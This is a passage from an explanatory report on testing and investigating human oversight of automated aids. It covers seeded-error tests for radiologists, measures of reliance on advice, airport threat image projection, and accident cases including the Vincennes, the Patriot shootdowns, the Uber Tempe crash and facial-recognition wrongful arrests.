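The best seeded errors are mistakes that the aid has made on the hospital's own patients. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) shows why the source of the errors matters. The researchers collected pairs of photographs that four commercial face-recognition systems had wrongly matched. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs from one system, nine of them false matches, without seeing the system's decision.

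The four systems were about equally accurate, but the volunteers caught more of the false matches from some systems than from others. They also caught fewer when a system's threshold for declaring a match was stricter. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the pairs it still matches wrongly also look more alike to people. A hospital therefore has to test its staff on errors from the aid they will use, and it should repeat the test when the supplier updates the aid or changes a threshold.

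A new aid may not have made enough known mistakes for a test, so the hospital may have to invent some. Invented errors tend to be too easy. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, first tried to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but they were so basic that the AI systems found them immediately. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome. The equivalent for an X-ray aid is a film with a faint tumour and the output "no finding". The test set should include both missed tumours and false alarms, since practice with one doesn't protect people against the other. It also needs difficult films with correct advice, or a radiologist could get a perfect score by rejecting all the aid's advice.

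### Waiting for trust to form

A short test full of errors probably overestimates the share of errors that staff will catch in service. Staff have little chance to become careless during the test, and people are also more likely to miss a target that seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

An aid that is wrong on 2% of films gives 49 right answers for every wrong one. The first seeded error should come after at least that many right answers, and preferably after several weeks of ordinary work with the aid. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, so no experiment shows how long to wait.

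The hospital should analyse each radiologist's first seeded error separately from later ones. In the life-support simulation, most students who had only heard about failures overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, but few overlooked the second. Averaging the two results would obscure this difference, and the first is closer to what happens when a trusted aid fails without warning.

Each person has only one first failure, so this result will be imprecise in a small department. If three of 12 radiologists overlook theirs, the observed rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 53%.

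### One hundred films

Suppose a radiologist judges whether each of 100 films shows a tumour, then sees the aid's answer and can change her own. She is right on 80 films at first, and the aid is right on 90.

| Her first answer | Aid's answer | Her final answer | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 73 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (corrected) | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 5 |
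| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong (shared) | 3 |

Her final score is 89 (73 + 12 + 4). She scores higher with the aid than without it, but slightly lower than the aid alone, so the check meets only one of the two goals an organisation might set for it.

The score does not show how she handled the aid's ten errors. She accepted six of them. In three of those cases she gave up a right answer, and in the other three she had made the same mistake herself. She corrected the other four errors but rejected right advice on five films, so 11 errors remained after her check, compared with ten if the aid had been used alone.

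A colleague with the same first answers could also score 89 by keeping all seven of her right answers when the aid was wrong and correcting nine of the 17 mistakes she made when it was right (73 + 7 + 9). She would accept only three of the aid's errors. If those errors are mostly missed tumours, her decisions are much safer, even though both totals are 89.

### Measures for yes-or-no answers

Several measures distinguish these outcomes. To calculate an omission rate, suppose also that six of the aid's ten errors were missed tumours and that the radiologist missed four of those six.

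| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | Right first answers changed to the aid's wrong answer ÷ all cases | 3/100 = 3% |
| Accepting right advice | Wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers where the aid was right | 12/17 = 71% |
| Resisting wrong advice | Right first answers kept ÷ right first answers where the aid was wrong | 4/7 = 57% |
| Aid's errors accepted | Aid's errors left in the final answers ÷ all the aid's errors | 6/10 = 60% |
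| Omission rate | Problems that the aid and the person both missed ÷ problems that the aid missed | 4/6 = 67% |

The second and third measures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which calls them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both measures count only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree, because when their first answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

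The two rates therefore leave out the three films on which the radiologist and the aid made the same mistake. A hospital should also report how many of the aid's errors reached the final answers, and how many of those the radiologist had also made on her own.

The rate at which people reject wrong advice has to be read together with the rate at which they accept right advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 online participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of the 16 reviews each of them saw. Without explanations, participants resisted 72% of the wrong advice, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise it. But they accepted only 30% of the right advice, so they kept their first answer about as often when it was wrong (70%) as when it was right (72%). They showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. With explanations,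 they kept their first answer 69% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, a small improvement.

A quick check is to add the two rates and subtract 100 points. Someone who switches in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of the evidence, scores about zero. Participants scored 1 point without explanations and 8 with them, and the radiologist scores 28 (71 + 57 − 100).

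*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers combine the two rates into a sum or a ratio, while others report them separately. A hospital should report both, because a single figure doesn't show which kind of mistake people make. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without them, so the gain did not come from catching the AI's errors.

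One measure in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is accuracy after an initial disagreement, which shows what the radiologist's own judgment adds. She and the aid initially disagreed on 24 films, and her final answer was right on 16 (67%). If she had always sided with the aid, she would have been right on 17.

### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

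If the radiologist lowers her estimate of the cancer risk from 40% to 10% after seeing the aid's estimate of 5%, the weight is (10 − 40)/(5 − 40), or 0.86. She has moved 86% of the way to the aid's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it.

The formula divides by zero when the first answer equals the advice, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. If her first answer is 40%, the advice is 41% and she settles on 45%, the weight is 5. Researchers often change weights above 1 to 1 and negative weights to 0, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can distort the average.

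They used a different version in their own experiment, which divides the size of the person's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. If the first answer is 40%, the advice is 50% and the final answer is 30%, the ordinary weight is −1, but this version gives 0.33, so a person who moved away from the advice appears to have moved a third of the way towards it. The averages of 0.48 and 0.54 in the pathology experiment may therefore include some movement away from the AI.

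Giving advice a high weight can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for independent, well-meant advice, and research in which people gave outside advice a weight of only about 0.3 on average. A hospital should calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice. If the two weights are the same, staff are not distinguishing good advice from bad, even if the average weight is moderate.

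### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. The hospital should calculate it separately for cases where the person and the aid agreed at first, because agreement can make people too sure. Suppose the radiologist's final confidence averages 99% on the 76 films where she and the aid agreed and 62% on the other 24:

| Films | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
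|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed at first | 99% | 96.1% | +2.9 points |
| Disagreed at first | 62% | 66.7% | −4.7 points |
| All 100 | 90.1% | 89% | +1.1 points |

She is too sure when the aid agrees with her and not sure enough when it doesn't. The two errors nearly cancel out, so she seems almost perfectly calibrated overall. At 99% confidence, she should expect fewer than one mistake in the 76 films where she and the aid agreed, but she made three, and nobody has a reason to look at those films again.

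### How many seeded errors are enough

A hundred ordinary films give little evidence of how well a radiologist resists wrong advice. The radiologist's 57% is based on seven films, so a 95% confidence interval for it runs from 25% to 84%. If the aid is wrong on 2% of films, she would have to read about 3,000 to meet 60 of its errors, but she would meet that many much sooner if seeded errors were added.

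Suppose the staff accept four of 60 seeded errors, or 6.7%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts than the usual plus-or-minus formula, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 2.6% to 15.9%. If the hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate a rate of at most 10%, this test would not show that it had met its limit. With 16 of 240 accepted, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 4.1% and 10.6%, still slightly too wide.

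Even if the staff accept none of 60 seeded errors, their true rate of accepting errors could still be about 5%, because at that rate they would have roughly a 5% chance of catching all 60 (0.95⁶⁰). To lower this upper limit to 1%, they would have to catch about 300 in a row.

These calculations all treat the errors as independent. If six radiologists see ten seeded errors each and only four errors are missed, all by the same person, the problem may lie with that person, and the result is weaker evidence about the department than 60 independent observations would be. The hospital should look at results for each person and each type of error before it relies on the average.

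### Why override rates mislead

Once the aid is in service, the easiest figure to collect is how often staff overrule it. Three radiologists with the same first answers as in the example could each overrule the aid on nine films:

| | Wrong advice overruled | Right advice overruled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 7 | 2 | 95 |
| Second radiologist | 4 | 5 | 89 |
| Third radiologist | 0 | 9 | 81 |

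The third radiologist would do better to copy the aid, yet a manager who saw only the override rate would judge all three equal. Raees and Papangelis make the same criticism of experiments that report only how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer. A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous, because overrides may fall when the aid improves or when people stop checking. The rate can be a reason to investigate, but a target for it would encourage staff to overrule the aid more or less often regardless of whether it was right.

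### Threat images at airports

Airports have long used seeded targets in daily work. Security screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear. *Threat image projection* inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the inserted picture, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. The system also notifies screeners of artificial threats they missed.

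In the largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. However, screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the inserted images. Scores on seeded cases can therefore identify weaker screeners and still overstate how well screeners as a group detect real items.

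Buser and colleagues also calculated how many images an airport needs to compare individual screeners. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. If a test has reliability *r*, one *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when a score has consequences for someone's job, took 159 images per screener.

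By the last half-year, those numbers had risen to 189 and 324, because the screeners found so many of the images that their scores hardly differed. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its stored images each year, which may not have been enough. The researchers advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the screeners' average score approaches 90%.

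Artificial-looking images can also inflate scores. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 screeners a simulated task with 600 images from an airport. About one image in six looked wrong, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners found badly aligned threats more easily. The effect was small, as the airport's screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of the inserted threats without those flaws, instead of 11.7%. In the United Kingdom, QinetiQ reviews the images for quality on behalf of the authorities, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

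Threat images test whether people stay alert during a search, not whether they resist bad advice. The machines in the four-year study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners had no aid to follow. The system also recorded no usable false-alarm rate, so a screener who suspected every bag would have scored well. A test of people using an AI aid has to put deliberate errors in the aid's output as well, and count how often people reject its correct advice.

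### Watching for drift

Individual users are poorly placed to notice that an aid is getting worse, as the heart-sound trial showed. Someone who can see everyone's results has a better chance.

In the example, the radiologist's first answers differ from the aid's on 24 films in 100. If the aid's error rate doubles to 20% and she is still right on seven in ten of the films it gets wrong, their answers will differ on 28. That change is too small to notice over 100 films. It would be noticeable over 2,000 films from the whole department, because disagreements would rise from 480 to 560 and chance would rarely move the total by more than about 40.

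But disagreement can also fall when the aid gets worse. If the ten extra errors in every 100 films are all mistakes the radiologist also makes, the two will disagree on only 14 films. The hospital should therefore investigate falls as well as rises, and it can't rely on disagreements alone.

The hospital also needs to know the correct answer for some randomly chosen cases, including those where the person and the aid agreed. Biopsy results aren't enough, because doctors seldom order a biopsy when both have called a film normal. Each month, two experts could read a random sample of films on which the person and the aid agreed, without seeing either answer, and the hospital could follow up the patients to find tumours that appeared later. It should compare the aid's confidence scores with these results, and analyse the results for children, older patients and each scanner separately.

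### What seeding costs

Suppose a radiologist reads 60 films a day at four minutes each, and the hospital adds 3% more cases with seeded errors, close to the airport's rate. She sees about 1.8 seeded cases a day, so 60 of them take 33 working days to accumulate and four hours in total to read. Ten radiologists together would reach 60 in less than four days, but that would only give a rate for the department. If, like the average screener, she needed 214 seeded cases to reach a reliability of 0.8, it would take about 119 working days. The hospital should therefore use early results to improve the check, not to rank its staff.

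Seeding also changes how much staff should trust the aid. In the earlier example of a radiologist who is right on 92% of films and an aid that is right on 98%, the aid is right in about 81% of their disagreements. If seeded errors raise the share of wrong advice she sees to 5%, the aid is right in only about 62%. She would be right to trust the advice she sees less, but she would then reject more good advice on real patients. The hospital can limit this by telling staff that it seeds errors, revealing each one as soon as they sign the film, and publishing the aid's error rate excluding the seeded cases.

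The seeded cases must not endanger anyone. An airport can alter the image of a real bag because the screener looks at it again straight away. A hospital should use old films and never attach false advice to a current patient's film, because a software fault or an interruption could leave the advice there. The software must also stop reports on seeded films from reaching a patient's record or a surgeon.

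Radiologists may learn to recognise old films by a missing history or an outdated scanner, so the hospital has to prepare these details as carefully as the errors. It should also run some tests outside the system, as airports do with covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as inserted pictures may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that no picture was inserted. A radiologist who suspects a tumour could make the same mistake on learning that the film is not a test.

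## Investigating accidents for signs of these biases

Seeded errors show how often staff miss an aid's mistakes, but an accident investigator has to work out whether that happened in one particular case. Suppose the radiologist's patient comes back a year later with a larger tumour, and the hospital asks why the radiologist signed the first film as normal. She may have trusted the machine, which is the easy explanation, but she might also have missed the same faint shadow without any aid.

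### The investigator's questions

It helps to ask first whether the evidence was available, then whether the person saw it, and then how they interpreted it, because nobody can ignore evidence that wasn't there or misinterpret something they never saw.

| Question | Where to look in the X-ray case |
|---|---|
| What did the aid display, and when? | The software's log, with its version and settings that day |
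| What contrary evidence was available? | Last year's film, one click away |
| Did she see it? | The record of the files she opened |
| How did she interpret what she saw? | Her draft report, and an interview about the shadow |
| How much time did she have? | The number of films waiting and the calls she took |
| What had design, training and orders taught her to expect? | The aid's past accuracy, her course, and her managers' targets |

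Investigators can easily neglect the last question, because the answer lies months back and involves people who were not in the room.

The investigator should then apply the *substitution test*, which the psychologist James Reason popularised. It asks whether someone with the same training and experience would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If not, punishing or replacing the radiologist won't prevent the next miss. Investigators often answer this by asking colleagues for their opinion, but a hospital can run the test as an experiment. It could hide the old film among ordinary ones, give the set to 20 radiologists, and show ten of them the aid's output, "no finding". If seven of those ten miss the tumour, and only two of the other ten do, then most of her colleagues would have made her mistake and the aid probably contributed. With groups this small, chance alone would produce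 a gap this wide about 7% of the time.

The 20 radiologists must not know why they are reading the film, because people who know how something ended overestimate how predictable the ending was (*hindsight bias*). Once an investigator knows where the tumour is, the shadow looks obvious. Looking at cases that ended well also helps guard against this bias. If the radiologist left the previous film unopened 200 times that month without harm, leaving it unopened was a habit, perhaps one that the whole department shares.

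Investigators are also prone to confirmation bias. An investigator who already suspects automation bias may find the unopened film and stop there, without asking what evidence would show that the aid made no difference.

### Right data, wrong reading on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship carried AEGIS, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. In the first official account, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the civil air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that the airliner had been climbing inside the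 corridor at a lower speed.

Fogarty's team could establish this because the ship's tapes recorded what each console displayed and which buttons its operator pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the tapes differed so much from the crew's memories that Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. An investigator with only interviews could easily have concluded that the aircraft had dived.

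AEGIS did not advise anyone to fire. CSET's researchers write that it identified a civilian aircraft, but Crowe pointed out in his review of the investigation that nobody had claimed it could identify aircraft types. The crew made that judgment, and got it wrong after one misleading signal. Aircraft answer radio queries with a code, through equipment called IFF (identification friend or foe). About three minutes after take-off, an operator received a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced an F-14. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airport and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. The code never appeared again, and the main radar system registered only the code that the control tower had assigned to the airliner.

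From then on, most of the crew treated the aircraft as a fighter. When it was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his console showed it climbing. Three others agreed, perhaps not independently. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console directly in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

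The medical experts suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which a person who is certain of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. This is confirmation bias without wrong advice from a machine. The crew announced an F-14 before anyone misread the altitude, and the consoles showed the correct altitude throughout, which supports this explanation. It is less certain that this is what happened in the coordinator's mind, because the experts were explaining reports that nothing in the recorded data could account for. The adviser made a different kind of mistake. He relied on a colleague who had misread the altitude, much as the paired students in the flight simulation may have relied on each other.

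The captain learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he fired, while his ship was fighting gunboats and turning hard at 30 knots. He first heard a report of a descent only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. Two senior reviewers disagreed about its importance. Crowe thought this report alone probably did not settle the matter, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. So even second-by-second records could prove the misreading but not that it caused the shootdown.

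The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence officers had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport. Ships had standing guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran an assumed enemy, so the crew started from a hostile label. The large screens that the captain watched did not display altitude. He did consider evidence against firing, though. He had permission to engage at 20 miles but held back because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals.

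### Wrong classifications in the Patriot shootdowns

In Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system acted on wrong output and shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into one of these shootdowns, that of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, received no reply and fired.

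The battery crew had very little evidence against the classification. Given the investigator's second question, that makes it harder to call this a textbook case of automation bias, as people often do. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of IFF query, one that every coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew could not see the wider air picture. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, someone who follows wrong output that nothing contradicts is not showing automation bias.

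The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their decision complied with the rules of engagement. A different crew with the same training would probably have fired too.

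Their training covered generic threats but not false alarms, so it also left them with a poor idea of how often the system might be wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights over the same 30 days. Suppose the system recognised all nine missiles and misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000. It would produce nine true warnings and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because the system mistook the Tornado for a different type of missile and one flight could pass several batteries. But they show that a warning from even a very accurate classifier can be a poor reason to fire when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

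The board of inquiry listed other contributory factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said that "no single cause was to blame" when he reported the findings to Parliament.

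### How the Army and the Navy prepared their operators

CSET compares the two systems because their automation is so similar. Both can leave identification to a person, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless someone stops them. The Army and the Navy made different choices about how to use these modes:

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Automatic engagement by default (2002 guidance) | Decisions by sailors |
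| Identifying a target | In automatic modes, the system classifies it | Several qualified sailors take part, and can identify manually even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that the equipment may be faulty |
| Fatal mistake | Two friendly aircraft in 2003 | An airliner in 1988 |

In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. This check added little, because the Army had taught that person that the system was right and that delay was dangerous. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, along with new software, displays and training to make it possible, and without those changes a confirm button would not have helped the crews.

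The comparison is weaker evidence about the Navy. CSET illustrates the Navy's scepticism with a training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, so the manual can't show what that crew had learned. Under the same passage, sailors must assume an enemy if time is short and the right IFF reply doesn't come, which is close to the reasoning that led the crew to fire. A handful of accidents also can't show which service's approach is safer, since Patriot crews face ballistic missiles that leave very little time for discussion. The comparison does show that buying the same kind of automation doesn't determine how people will use it, so an investigator has to read the doctrine and the training plan as well as the software's specification.

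The aircraft makers Airbus and Boeing differ in a similar way. Airbus software stops a pilot from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's warns the pilot but lets them override it. CSET's researchers consider both approaches safe when the maker applies them consistently. Problems arise when a system behaves differently from how its users have learned to expect. Boeing added stabilising software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed in its hazard analysis. For an AI aid, the equivalent is the assumption in the safety case that the clinician will check its output. An investigator should compare that assumption with what clinicians were doing before the accident.

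### The driver who wasn't watching

In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds. These times come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

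| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but never classifies her correctly |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an imminent collision and holds back the brakes for one second |
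| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer |

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Its calculation is a good example of how to resist hindsight. Investigators allowed for the fact that drivers on a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane, rather than counting from the moment the sensors first detected the pedestrian.

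The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity. She spent nearly a third of the journey looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers more than half a kilometre in that time. Phones distract ordinary drivers too, but with the automation driving, she could look away for much longer than anyone could while steering.

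The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and nothing suggests confirmation bias. Complacency also fits better than automation bias in the narrower sense, because she had no wrong advice to weigh against what was happening on the road. The display gave no alert, and she was looking at neither the display nor the road.

Uber's own decisions explain much of the accident. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and its own software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Five months before the accident, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched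 the recordings.

Investigators could have used those recordings to apply the substitution test. If many operators looked away for long stretches, the problem was the job, but if only this one streamed videos, it was partly her. CSET reports that shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, Tesla's president tested the system and became "so comfortable under Autopilot" that he "ended up blowing by exits" while busy with emails and calls. If a person with his knowledge of the product stopped paying attention, ordinary owners were likely to do so too. The US road-safety regulator later linked at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers, and concluded that the design did too little to keep them engaged.

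When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures address known limits of human vigilance and would make sense regardless of who had been driving.

### When the second check depends on the first

Facial-recognition software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a large database and returns the most similar faces. Police can have days to check a false match, far longer than the minute a missile crew has or the few seconds a driver has, but they have still arrested the wrong people. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counted Robert Dillon as the fifteenth person in the United States wrongly arrested because of a false match. The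 Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure, at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, and calls such errors "as much human as machine".

The two counts presumably use different standards of proof. Neither can include people who never learned that software had picked them out, and the counts can't be used to calculate an error rate without the number of searches. Dillon's account is a claim in a lawsuit, not a finding. Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black.

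Many of these arrests probably involved more than one check, and the checks may have looked convincing together. A detective gets a match, puts the man's photograph in a line-up with five others, and a witness picks him. The detective appears to have two pieces of evidence, but the software chose this man out of a huge number of people because he looks like the person in the picture. Even if he is innocent, a witness may pick him for the same reason.

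Suppose a match is right half the time, and a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If witnesses pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86% (0.6/0.7). If they pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, it rises only to 55% (0.6/1.1). With these invented rates, a detective who treats the line-up as independent of the match would be about 31 percentage points too confident. The radiologist makes the same mistake when she counts the aid's agreement as a second reading.

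An officer who compares the two photographs personally has the same problem, since volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment often accepted false matches from commercial systems. A useful check is one that a lookalike would fail, such as where the suspect's phone was at the time, whether his height, tattoos or fingerprints fit, or whether anyone can place him elsewhere. An investigator reviewing a wrongful arrest should find out which of these the detective could have checked beforehand, and whether anything already in the file suggested that the match was wrong.

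Detroit police have changed their practice after three such arrests. A 2024 settlement of one lawsuit bars them from arresting someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from a match. Searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but the fall does not show that detectives check the remaining matches better.

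The British Post Office made a comparable mistake on a much larger scale with ordinary accounting software. According to CSET, the faulty system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 local branch managers. Each shortfall could look like theft to someone who trusted the software's figures. The number of cases should have raised doubts, because one faulty program was a far more likely explanation than hundreds of dishonest managers. An organisation that investigates its cases one at a time can miss this sort of evidence.

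### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what the system did. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice made the speed readings inconsistent, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, facing a flurry of alerts, stalled the aircraft. Blaming the pilots for failing to fly the plane can obscure the fact that automation had left them little practice in flying it under those conditions.

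Investigators can also use the term "automation bias" to blame the operator while sounding scientific. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green agrees with the NTSB's Tempe investigation that a person who repeatedly drives the same route behind an automated system will inevitably lose vigilance. But he objects to the NTSB then naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors. In his view, the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind.

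The objection is strong about the ranking of causes. If humans are as poor at monitoring automation as the NTSB concluded, a company that relies on one person to do it has made the more basic mistake. But the tendency to lose vigilance after many uneventful laps doesn't fully excuse streaming a video throughout the trip. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture at length, and federal rules bar it from assigning fault. People who read only the one-sentence probable cause may miss both points.

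Official inquiries do not always blame the operator. The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. In the *Vincennes* case, the Secretary of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure, according to the US Department of Defense, and Admiral Crowe held Iran principally responsible. But Crowe was reviewing the investigation of an incident about which he had given the public the inaccurate first account. An inquiry can be lenient to individuals and still protect the organisation, so when a hospital investigates an aid that it chose and paid for, someone from outside should have access to the logs.

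### What a finding has to show

The terms in this field make claims of different strengths, and an investigator should use the strongest one only if the evidence supports it:

| Finding | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Omission or commission error | The aid missed a problem or gave wrong advice, and the person went along with it |
| Automation bias | Also, the person had contrary evidence within reach and time to use it, and people without the aid make this error less often |
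| Complacency | A record of many decisions in which the person checked less than the aid's reliability warranted |
| Confirmation bias | A belief that the person held before the evidence arrived, and evidence that they sought or interpreted one-sidedly to fit it |
| False confidence | Stated confidence over many decisions, compared with accuracy |

The hardest requirement is a comparison with people who lack the aid, and investigators can rarely get one from a single accident. They can make the comparison in a simulator or with a set of old films. If neither is available, they can report that the operator followed the wrong advice, but attributing this to automation bias is a guess.

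A finding should also state the conditions in the same sentence as the error, so that nobody can quote one without the other. A finding that "the radiologist showed automation bias" leads only to a reminder to be careful. Suppose the hospital instead writes that she missed a tumour when the aid displayed "no finding", that she had three minutes for the film and did not open the previous one, and that seven of ten colleagues missed the same tumour when they saw the same output. The hospital could then display the earlier film automatically, allow a fourth minute, and repeat the test with ten other radiologists to see whether fewer of them miss the tumour.
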